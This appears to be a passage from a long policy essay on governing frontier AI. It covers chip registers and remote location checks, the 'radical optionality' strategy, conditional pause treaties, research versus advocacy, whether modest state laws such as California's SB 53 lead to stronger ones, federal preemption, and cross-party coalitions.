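**Inspections and a chip register.** Governments declare which data centres contain AI chips, and operators record who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If a data centre declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 elsewhere, a random check of 100 would have about a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). Cameras and guarded perimeters can make it harder to move chips between visits.

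Inspectors would not find chips that a government never declared. To limit that problem, they could track new chips from the factories. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced kinds. Older chips would be harder to track because millions already existed and nobody had a central record of them. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to help find them.

A trusted server can check a chip's location over a network by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. A cheater can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

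Remote location checks could show that a chip has left its declared region, without requiring a country to let foreign inspectors into the building. The checks fail if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

Limiting communication between a data centre's chips could make large training runs hard to carry out while still letting the operator run a chatbot. Thousands of chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips that only answer users' questions can work in smaller groups and send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.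 They would need access to the equipment, but not to the company's code.

The weakness here is that researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication, so a connection that is too slow for training today might be fast enough in a few years.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | Readiness and lead time, as estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Detects declared chips that have gone missing | Technically ready; a register would take under a year |
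| Location checks built into new chips | Detects chips outside their declared region | At least two years, and over a year more to replace much of the existing stock |
| Location checks in a tamper-proof device added to existing chips | Detects chips outside their declared region | One to two years to develop, and about a year to produce and fit |
| Limits on communication | Prevents groups of chips from joining in a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |

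The lead time for a verification method begins when somebody funds the work, so a method that needed two years in 2024 still needs two years if nobody has started. That is a good reason to begin before a treaty is feasible. Inspections need little preparation, but they are the hardest method for a government that fears spying to accept, because foreigners have to enter its data centres.

### Radical optionality

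Verification helps governments that have already decided on a limit. For those still undecided, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) propose a strategy they call "radical optionality," in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but spends freely on the ability to regulate well later.

Winter and Bullock list five assumptions in one version of their essay:

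1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will develop, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some government oversight because it has military as well as civilian uses.
5. Capable institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

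The version of *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) dated 20 April 2026 leaves out the assumption about benefits. Its argument for building capacity needs only the other four assumptions, so a pessimist can accept that argument. Its case against immediate strict limits still depends on some optimism. Winter and Bullock say that nobody can yet compare the benefits and risks with any certainty, and they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run.

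Most of the proposed powers are for gathering information. Developers would have to report on their models and how they handle risk, and the law would protect employees who revealed dangers to the government. Agencies could share what they learned with each other and with allied governments. They would also build the capacity to test models before release, under voluntary and mandatory schemes, and could update legal definitions without a new statute. The government would publish voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft.

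All of this needs skilled staff. In a July restatement, Bullock (2026) says Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and calls for easier hiring and contracting. Winter and Bullock think a programme is worth the money even if it has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 percent chance of making the transition to transformative AI safer.

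People who urge caution about early rules cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made most of the law obsolete almost immediately. They argue that governments did better by leaving the early internet alone. These examples show that legislators can misjudge a technology, but neither a bad law on home taping nor the lack of a law could have contributed to a catastrophe.

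People who want a pause or a ban object that the strategy postpones the limits they consider urgent. Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for proof may act only after a company has trained a dangerous one. Officials would then have to control every copy and every use, which is much more intrusive than stopping a training run. Meanwhile, more chips spread around the world, and governments may build secret facilities.

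Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They think it would be bad policy, but say its supporters should back radical optionality while they keep campaigning for more. Bullock concedes that anyone confident in restrictive rules will find radical optionality insufficient, though better than nothing.

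That reply works for a campaigner who can do both, but less well if legislators treat new reporting duties as a substitute for limits, or if a dangerous model arrives before the new institutions are ready. A government also needs legal authority to act on what its experts discover. In June 2026 the Trump administration, worried about the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. In a LawAI commentary, Bullock cited this abrupt, improvised licensing as evidence that Congress urgently needs to establish a proper framework. The episode also shows that the US government can restrict a model at short notice without such a framework, if an old law happens to apply.

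### Conditional commitments

Parties who disagree about whether AI is dangerous may be able to agree on what to do if it proves to be. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty based on this kind of conditional agreement. Once a model's training passed a computing threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

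A trigger makes agreement easier because each government can weigh the losses from a pause by how likely it thinks the trigger is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would lose 100 units from a pause. A government that puts the chance of the trigger at 5 percent expects to lose 5 units by signing. A more worried government may put the chance at 60 percent and expect to lose 60 units, but it also thinks a pause would be worth far more than 100 units if the trigger were met. Both can sign, although the first would have rejected an immediate pause.

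On what should trigger a pause, Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers to order a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with a model's help, then designing tests to provide it. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to show that its model is safe. Uncertainty makes it harder for whichever side bears the burden of proof, so negotiators would fight over who bears it as much as over the pause itself.

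Companies have made conditional promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's decision is evidence against relying on a trigger that binds only one company. Such a promise is easy to make while the trigger is remote, because it requires little of the company. It can become hard to keep as the trigger approaches, because the company would have to stop while its rivals continue, and it can rewrite its own policy.

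A treaty or a law would change some of these incentives. Competitors would have to stop too, and someone other than the developer would decide whether the trigger had occurred. The draft law that Anthropic gave to Congress in October 2026 takes this approach and would let the government block dangerous models. But governments can also abandon commitments that become burdensome. MIRI's draft treaty would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which would give the other members time to respond if the departing country complied. The Anthropic case is not evidence of how well that would work, and no conditional treaty on frontier AI has yet had its trigger met.

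### Research or advocacy

Groups preparing for a policy window disagree about whether to spend more on research or on persuading legislators. Green-Lowe, the director of CAIP, argued that the movement to reduce AI risk spent far too little on advocacy, and estimated that at least three people researched American AI governance for every one who promoted a policy. Many proposals stayed in papers because nobody had turned them into bills or shown them to a legislator. Congressional staff have little time for AI, and few will work out the details of an idea themselves.

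Funders who prefer research worry that advocacy can backfire. Unlike a poor study, which only wastes money, a poor campaign can tie an issue to one party or help to pass a bad law that is hard to replace. Outsiders also struggle to identify good advocates, because much of advocates' work is private. CAIP's record is inconclusive. A former employee blamed its closure partly on funders and partly on the group's mistakes, including hiring too fast, and admitted that nobody really knew how much it had achieved.

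In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone proposes dividing the work. Some people would try to increase political interest, others would look for policies that also serve a government's existing goals, and others would prepare blueprints for when stricter rules become possible. No single organisation could do all of this well, but several could if they coordinated.

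The best use of extra money probably depends on the kind of preparation. Verification still needs engineers, because lobbying can't produce a chip that protects its secret key. For licensing and mandatory audits, legislators already have several texts to choose from, so another general paper on why audits matter would probably add less than someone who can explain an existing bill to a committee and revise it when the committee objects. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years has another reason to favour advocacy, since research that takes five years would arrive too late.

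Research also survives a funding cut better than advocacy does. CAIP's bill was still usable after the group closed, but its staff's relationships with congressional offices were not, and Green-Lowe had warned that rebuilding them would be harder for whoever came next. A funder who wants advocates in place for a crisis therefore has to keep paying them through the years without one, when they have the fewest results to show.

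American tax law encourages donors to fund research rather than lobbying. Gifts to a charity that does research are generally tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. CAIP chose a legal status that let it lobby freely, so its donors generally got no deduction. Some of the imbalance that Green-Lowe complained about may come from these rules rather than from a judgement about which work is more useful.

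## Whether weak laws lead to strong ones

Supporters who have a strong bill ready but lack the votes for it can try to pass a weaker one in the meantime. The argument for doing so, often called incrementalism, has four premises:

1. A modest law can pass now, and a strong one can't.
2. Once in force, the modest law builds institutions, data and supporters.
3. These make a stronger law more likely than it would have been without the modest one.
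4. The stronger law arrives in time to prevent the harm.

California, New York and Illinois have passed modest frontier AI laws, which bears out the first premise. The other three premises are disputed. The third is especially hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if the modest law had not passed.

### How one policy changes the next

Policy feedback is the way an adopted policy changes interests, institutions and expectations, and so changes what can pass next. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave the best-known account of it in a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*, arguing that policies give people resources and reasons to organise, and shape what they think government is for. Officials acquire skills and budgets. Companies and households make plans that assume the policy will last, which makes it harder to reverse.

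American Social Security is the standard example of a weak law that became stronger. The 1935 law left out farm and domestic workers and paid only modest pensions. Congress added survivors and dependants in 1939, many of the excluded workers in the 1950s, and disabled people in 1956. The political scientist Andrea Campbell showed that the programme helped make older Americans one of the most politically active age groups, and they defended it against cuts.

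Feedback can also work against a policy. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, to cover catastrophic illness and charged the beneficiaries for it. Many of them objected so strongly that Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

Frontier AI laws are at a disadvantage here because their benefits are harder to notice than a monthly pension payment. Someone who is spared a cyberattack because a developer followed its safety plan will never know it.

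Climate policy may be a closer parallel, since a carbon tax, like a licensing law, imposes obvious costs on organised companies. In 2015 Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman argued in *Science* that governments had often prepared the way for carbon pricing by subsidising renewable power or requiring utilities to buy it. These policies created companies that stood to gain from limits on fossil fuels. Germany, for example, guaranteed a price for renewable electricity in 1990. When utilities pressed for cuts to that price in 1997, turbine makers, farmers who owned turbines and a metalworkers' union campaigned together and largely defeated the cuts. Parliament passed a more generous law three years later.

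Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner added in 2017 that early support made clean technology cheaper, which lowered the cost of later limits. They warned that the favoured industries could capture too much of the money and that the eventual limits might be too weak. In 2018 Michael Pahle, Meckling and colleagues argued that an early step helps only if it removes whatever blocks the next one, such as high costs, opposition from likely losers, a lack of administrative capacity, or fear that other countries will not follow.

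Weak laws do not reliably lead to strong ones. Texas began requiring renewable power in 1999 and became the leading American state for wind energy, but it has never adopted a carbon price.

A law that makes AI developers publish safety plans gives no company a new product to sell, so it lacks the main mechanism in the climate cases. Mandatory audits are an exception, because auditors earn money from the rule and would earn more from a stricter one. A developer that already takes expensive precautions may also want a law that makes its rivals take them.

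### Telling a step from a substitute

A modest law is a step if it leaves a government better able to adopt the larger measure. It is a substitute if it satisfies the demand for that measure, or gives powerful people something they would lose if the larger measure passed. Four questions help to tell which it is:

- **Does it create an agency, or give an existing one staff and powers?** Officials who have spent three years reading safety plans know where the plans fall short.
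- **Does it create a reporting duty?** Incident reports can give legislators evidence for a stricter rule, though confidential ones have less political effect.
- **Does it create a constituency?** Auditors, insurers or compliant companies may defend the law and ask for more.
- **Does it contain a clause that officials can tighten?** If so, the next step may not need another vote.

A law can also create a constituency for leaving things as they are. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. They would then have a reason to defend that protection, and could tell legislators that oversight already existed. Ball would not see this as a defect, because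 the scheme is meant as an alternative to a central regulator, which Ball expects would adapt too slowly.

Legislators can reuse part of such a scheme in a stricter law. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, also relies on licensed private auditors, but it requires the largest developers to undergo their audits.

### California's strong bill and its weak one

The same California senator, Scott Wiener, wrote a strong frontier AI bill that failed and a weaker one that became law.

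SB 1047, the strong bill, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and be able to shut its model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

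Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his veto message. Newsom argued that the bill's focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

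Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It emphasised transparency and recommended independent evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the first bill's shutdown requirement, limit on releasing dangerous models and duties for computing providers. Wiener added a compulsory independent audit in July 2025, but according to CSIS, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators under the final text.

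SB 53 does not address the objection in Newsom's veto message. Like the vetoed bill, it covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators removed that clause. The two bills differ most in the burden they place on companies, which suggests that this burden mattered more to the outcome than the size of the models.

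New York moved in the same direction. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Early versions would have required audits and forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models. In the table, "dropped" means an earlier version of the bill contained the provision.

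| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | California SB 53, 2025 | New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Yes, from 2028 |
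| Duty to withhold a dangerous model | Yes | No | Dropped | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on disclosure, the New York bill and a similar one in Massachusetts quickly moved towards the same terms. If so, a weak law made stronger bills weaker, the opposite of what the third premise predicts.

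Illinois is the best evidence on the other side. Its law copies most of California's and restores the yearly audit. The state's House passed it unanimously in May 2026, as Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. At the signing in July, the bill's House sponsor pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model and its cyberattack capabilities, according to Carson (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It is therefore uncertain why Illinois went further than California. California's example may have made an audit seem like a small addition, or alarm over Mythos that spring may have made legislators willing to go further regardless of what California had done, or both.

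The four questions give a different ranking from the table. California's law has a reporting duty but no new regulator, and the yearly review of its definitions produces only recommendations. New York's law looks lighter on paper, but *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the research group Future of Privacy Forum, notes that it gives the state power to make rules. The law also sets up a frontier AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An active regulator could therefore tighten some details without new legislation. Illinois has done the most to create a constituency for its law, since auditors will depend on it for business. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* points out that the audits start only in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

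Such a delay is risky for the law's supporters. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, then postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the main duties applied, the state replaced the act with a lighter law based on giving people notice. The original had not been in force long enough for people to benefit from it, but companies that expected it to cost them money had organised against it from the start.

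### Preemption

Opponents of state AI laws can ask Congress to preempt them with a single federal law, which would stop the progression from weak laws to strong ones in every state at once.

In the first large attempt to block state AI laws, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. They offered to cut it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Party leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed again.

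President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

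Threats can work even if the legal theory behind them fails. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* found that the threat of losing broadband money led Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for listing the state laws it considered onerous. In other states, the number of AI bills kept rising.

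Supporters of strong rules face a harder choice with the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to be the most affected. In exchange, it would create a federal regime that scores better on the four questions than any of those state laws. The largest developers would have to be audited within a year and then every six months. The Commerce Secretary could make rules, and an official would recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2028. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

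An advocate who accepted this bargain would gain a national law but lose the chance for a state to go beyond it. Suppose five states each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of passing a stronger law. The chance that at least one succeeds within three years is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 79 percent. If only Congress can act and it has the same 10 percent chance each year, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27 percent. The trade might still be worthwhile because a federal law would cover the whole country. But California, New York and Illinois already influence developers everywhere. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

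The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, grew out of the frontier part of this draft. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would preserve their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared House committees and none had reached the floor.

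As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This would let states keep moving from weak laws to stronger ones, though someone would have to decide which of two different laws protects people more. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

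### From principles to binding rules

Governments often approach treaties in the same gradual way, agreeing first on principles, then on shared standards, and only later on obligations. This has sometimes worked quickly. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little, but it led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. It can also take a generation. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two binding covenants based on it did not take effect until 1976.

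Britain proposed a new first step for AI governance on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have reason to trust that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

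Alongside the proposal, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The second and third guardrails resemble the American state laws, so a government that endorsed them would already have examples of how to carry them out. The compact could also lead to binding rules. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering its testing expertise to other countries. If several governments tested models in the same way, they could later write a shared test into law with less argument about what it measures.

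But the G20 works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot bind its members. Agreement on a principle such as human control is also weak evidence that governments would accept the same limit. The United States and China could both endorse the principle but disagree about whether an automated research laboratory with one human supervisor complied.

Earlier AI summits are a discouraging precedent. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next year, in Seoul, leading companies promised to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. The 2025 summit in Paris replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. CSIS describes a general shift at these meetings towards investment and adoption. The Seoul promise may have had some effect,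 since Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public in April 2026 was consistent with it. But Anthropic made that decision itself, and another company could have decided differently.

Britain's plans show how a first step can delay another measure. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. If the negotiations are slow, the compact will have taken the place of a domestic law, even if it is a step towards stronger regulation internationally.

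### Objections to going step by step

A common worry is that a weak law reduces the pressure for a strong one, and experiments on climate policy give this some support. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The effect went away when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve. Supporters of a modest AI law might avoid the same effect by being frank about the law's limits, although a legislator who wants credit for solving the problem may not welcome that.

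A weak law can be worth passing even if it reduces the pressure for a strong one. Suppose a weak law provides 10 units of safety and a strong one provides 100, and the strong law has a 20 percent chance of passing if the weak one fails. Holding out is then worth 20 units on average. Passing the weak law provides 10 units for certain and a chance *p* of gaining 90 more, so it is better when 10 + 90*p* is greater than 20, or when *p* is above about 11 percent. The weak law could therefore cut the chance of a strong one almost in half and still be worth passing. But if the weak law provides only 2 units, *p* must stay above about 18 percent, so even a slight loss of pressure makes passing it a mistake. The dispute therefore depends on how much good a disclosure law does by itself, and people who fear extinction tend to think it does very little.

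Companies also learn to shape these laws. CSIS finds that the bills that became law match what the industry was already doing, and that the same few developers advised on both the American bills and the European rules. Such a law may let a company choose how strict its own duties are. SB 53, for example, lets a developer change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had promised to pause could withdraw the promise without breaking the law.

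However, a disclosure law can divide the industry. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The climate research suggests that splits like this help later laws to pass. But a company that supports one law may be trying to keep the rules at a level it can easily meet, so its support for the next law would be better evidence that it favors stronger rules.

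For anyone who expects dangerous AI soon, the most serious problem with starting from weak laws is how slowly stronger ones follow. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026. Illinois will require them from January 2028, nearly four years after Wiener introduced SB 1047. If each further provision took as long, licensing or limits on computing power would arrive in the 2030s. In climate policy, Europe's carbon market came fifteen years after Germany's first renewable electricity law.

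Incrementalists can reply that the steps need not come at a steady pace. After a serious accident, the Illinois legislature could amend its audit law to bar a developer that failed an audit from releasing the model. The amendment would take a few lines, because the auditors, definitions and penalties would already be in place. This possibility strengthens the case for passing the audit law now, but it doesn't support the fourth premise for someone who expects the first serious accident to be irreparable.

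Some supporters of a pause reject starting with weak laws as appeasement. They argue that SB 1047 was already a compromise, because it let companies build whatever they wanted, covered only the largest models and mostly required sensible precautions. The industry still fought it fiercely, and the governor vetoed it. These supporters conclude that moderation gains nothing and that campaigners should instead make strict measures politically acceptable.

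The history of SB 1047 partly supports them. Leicht observed in 2024 that many of the bill's critics, including academics who favour open-source AI and smaller companies, kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions. Whether the bill was moderate is less clear. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time, and EU negotiators never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

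Later bills with fewer duties did pass, and the Illinois House approved one with no votes against. Moderating the bills therefore achieved something, though they require much less than SB 1047 would have. No American state yet requires developers to withhold a model that is too dangerous, and legislators in both California and New York have considered such a duty and dropped it.

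## Building coalitions across political divides

Most Americans tell pollsters they want strict rules for AI, but answering a poll doesn't commit them to act. Groups that coordinate as a coalition can pay for campaigns, win votes from more than one party, and send speakers whom a particular audience already trusts. An evangelical leader, for example, can reach voters who would ignore a computer scientist from Berkeley.

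A coalition can also protect a measure when another party takes power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had few Republican defenders, so President Trump lost little by revoking it. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate or override a veto.

The First Step Act of 2018, which shortened some federal prison sentences, came out of this kind of alliance. Liberal groups wanted fewer people in prison and less racial injustice. Conservative groups, some funded by the industrialist Charles Koch, cared more about the cost of prisons and about giving offenders a second chance. The Senate passed the bill 87 to 12, and President Trump signed it. The law was modest, though, and no industry as rich as AI stood to lose from it.

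### Which alliances should last

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the *advocacy coalition framework* in the late 1980s to explain who sides with whom in policy disputes that last a decade or more. In this framework, a coalition can include researchers, journalists and officials as well as lobbyists, provided they share certain beliefs and coordinate to a significant degree.

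The framework sorts beliefs by how hard they are to change. *Deep core beliefs* concern human nature and basic values, such as whether liberty matters more than equality. People apply them to every political subject and rarely give them up. *Policy core beliefs* apply those values to one field. They cover how serious a problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts most, and whether government should step in. *Secondary beliefs* concern details, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, and people trade them fairly easily.

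Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Allies with different deep beliefs can still work together for years if they see the policy field the same way. If they agree only on a secondary matter, such as one clause in a bill, they will probably stop working together once the bill passes or fails.

By this test, the alliance between populists of the left and right has a fairly solid basis. Senator Hawley told a conservative conference in 2025 that AI threatens the common man, and attacked transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to go beyond the human condition. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his Senate office, quotes him as saying that the American republic rests on the common man's worth and liberty. Senator Sanders argues from economic class. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent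 AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. Both reach the policy core belief that a few companies endanger ordinary people and that government should restrain them.

Agreement about the danger alone is a weaker basis for a coalition. In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column for the conservative outlet The Blaze, a supporter of free markets and limited government "completely" agrees with Sanders that Congress and the media discuss AI too little. Someone with those views might still oppose a new federal agency with the power to license models.

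Alliances are weakest when two groups want the same thing for unrelated reasons. A town that opposes a data centre over electricity bills is, for the moment, on the same side as a campaigner who wants fewer AI chips worldwide. If the company builds in another state instead, the town gets what it wanted, but the campaigner gains almost nothing.

The framework works best in fields where the sides have had ten years or more to form. Most of the AI alliances are much younger, so their current membership is a poor guide to who will still be cooperating in 2030.

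### What each group wants

The table is a simplification, since each group has internal disagreements. For each group, the last column gives a narrower deal that might satisfy many members while leaving frontier development largely unaffected.

| Group | Main demands | A narrower deal that might satisfy many members |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Mandatory testing, licensing, a pause or a ban on superintelligence | Disclosure rules, for the more moderate groups |
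| Child-safety groups | Tested chatbots, limits on emotional manipulation, liability for companies | A law on children's use of chatbots |
| Unions | Bargaining rights, a say in how employers use AI, protection from displacement | Agreements with particular employers or AI companies |
| Artists | Consent and payment for the use of their work, control over digital copies of themselves | Licensing fees and a law on digital replicas |
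| Opponents of data centres | Local control, lower electricity bills, sometimes a moratorium | Companies pay for their own power or build elsewhere |
| Religious groups | Protection of human dignity, family life and human relationships | Rules on AI companions and weapons |
| National-security conservatives | No American chips or technology for China, secure models | Stricter export controls |
| Progressives | Less corporate power, shared economic gains, public control | Antitrust action, taxes or new benefits |

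Most of these groups can find their concerns in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute released in March. The declaration has been signed by 313 organisations and 908 people, including Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division; and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term. It repeats the institute's 2025 call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. It would also require companies to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, make developers legally liable for defects, and impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

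In an accompanying poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Although support for the two measures was similar, legislators have more reason to take up child safety, because bereaved parents advocate for it and it is much easier to put into a bill.

The declaration leaves out data centres, chip exports, copyright and collective bargaining, and some people would probably have refused to sign if it had taken a position on all four. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supports "the spirit" of the principles but added its own statement, in which it asks for stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. A union with this view could oppose a perfectly safe AI system because it replaces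 workers, whereas many people in the catastrophic-risk groups would welcome such a system.

Data centres also divide the allies. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building them, as the Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* noted. National-security conservatives generally want the computing power in the United States, under the control of American companies and agencies. Some critics of the industry also dislike their allies. Axios describes a view that warnings of extinction are themselves hype for AI companies and distract from harms on a human scale.

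Religious groups do not fit neatly on either side of these disputes. In July 2026 the Vatican hosted a meeting of Nobel laureates that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The organisers presented it as an outgrowth of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). A church that worries about an arms race has reason to favour a treaty with China, while its members may agree most with the conservatives on family life.

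### Sanders, Bannon and the Pro-Human Assembly

The declaration came out of a meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. About 90 people attended, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressive organisers and media figures from Trump's movement.

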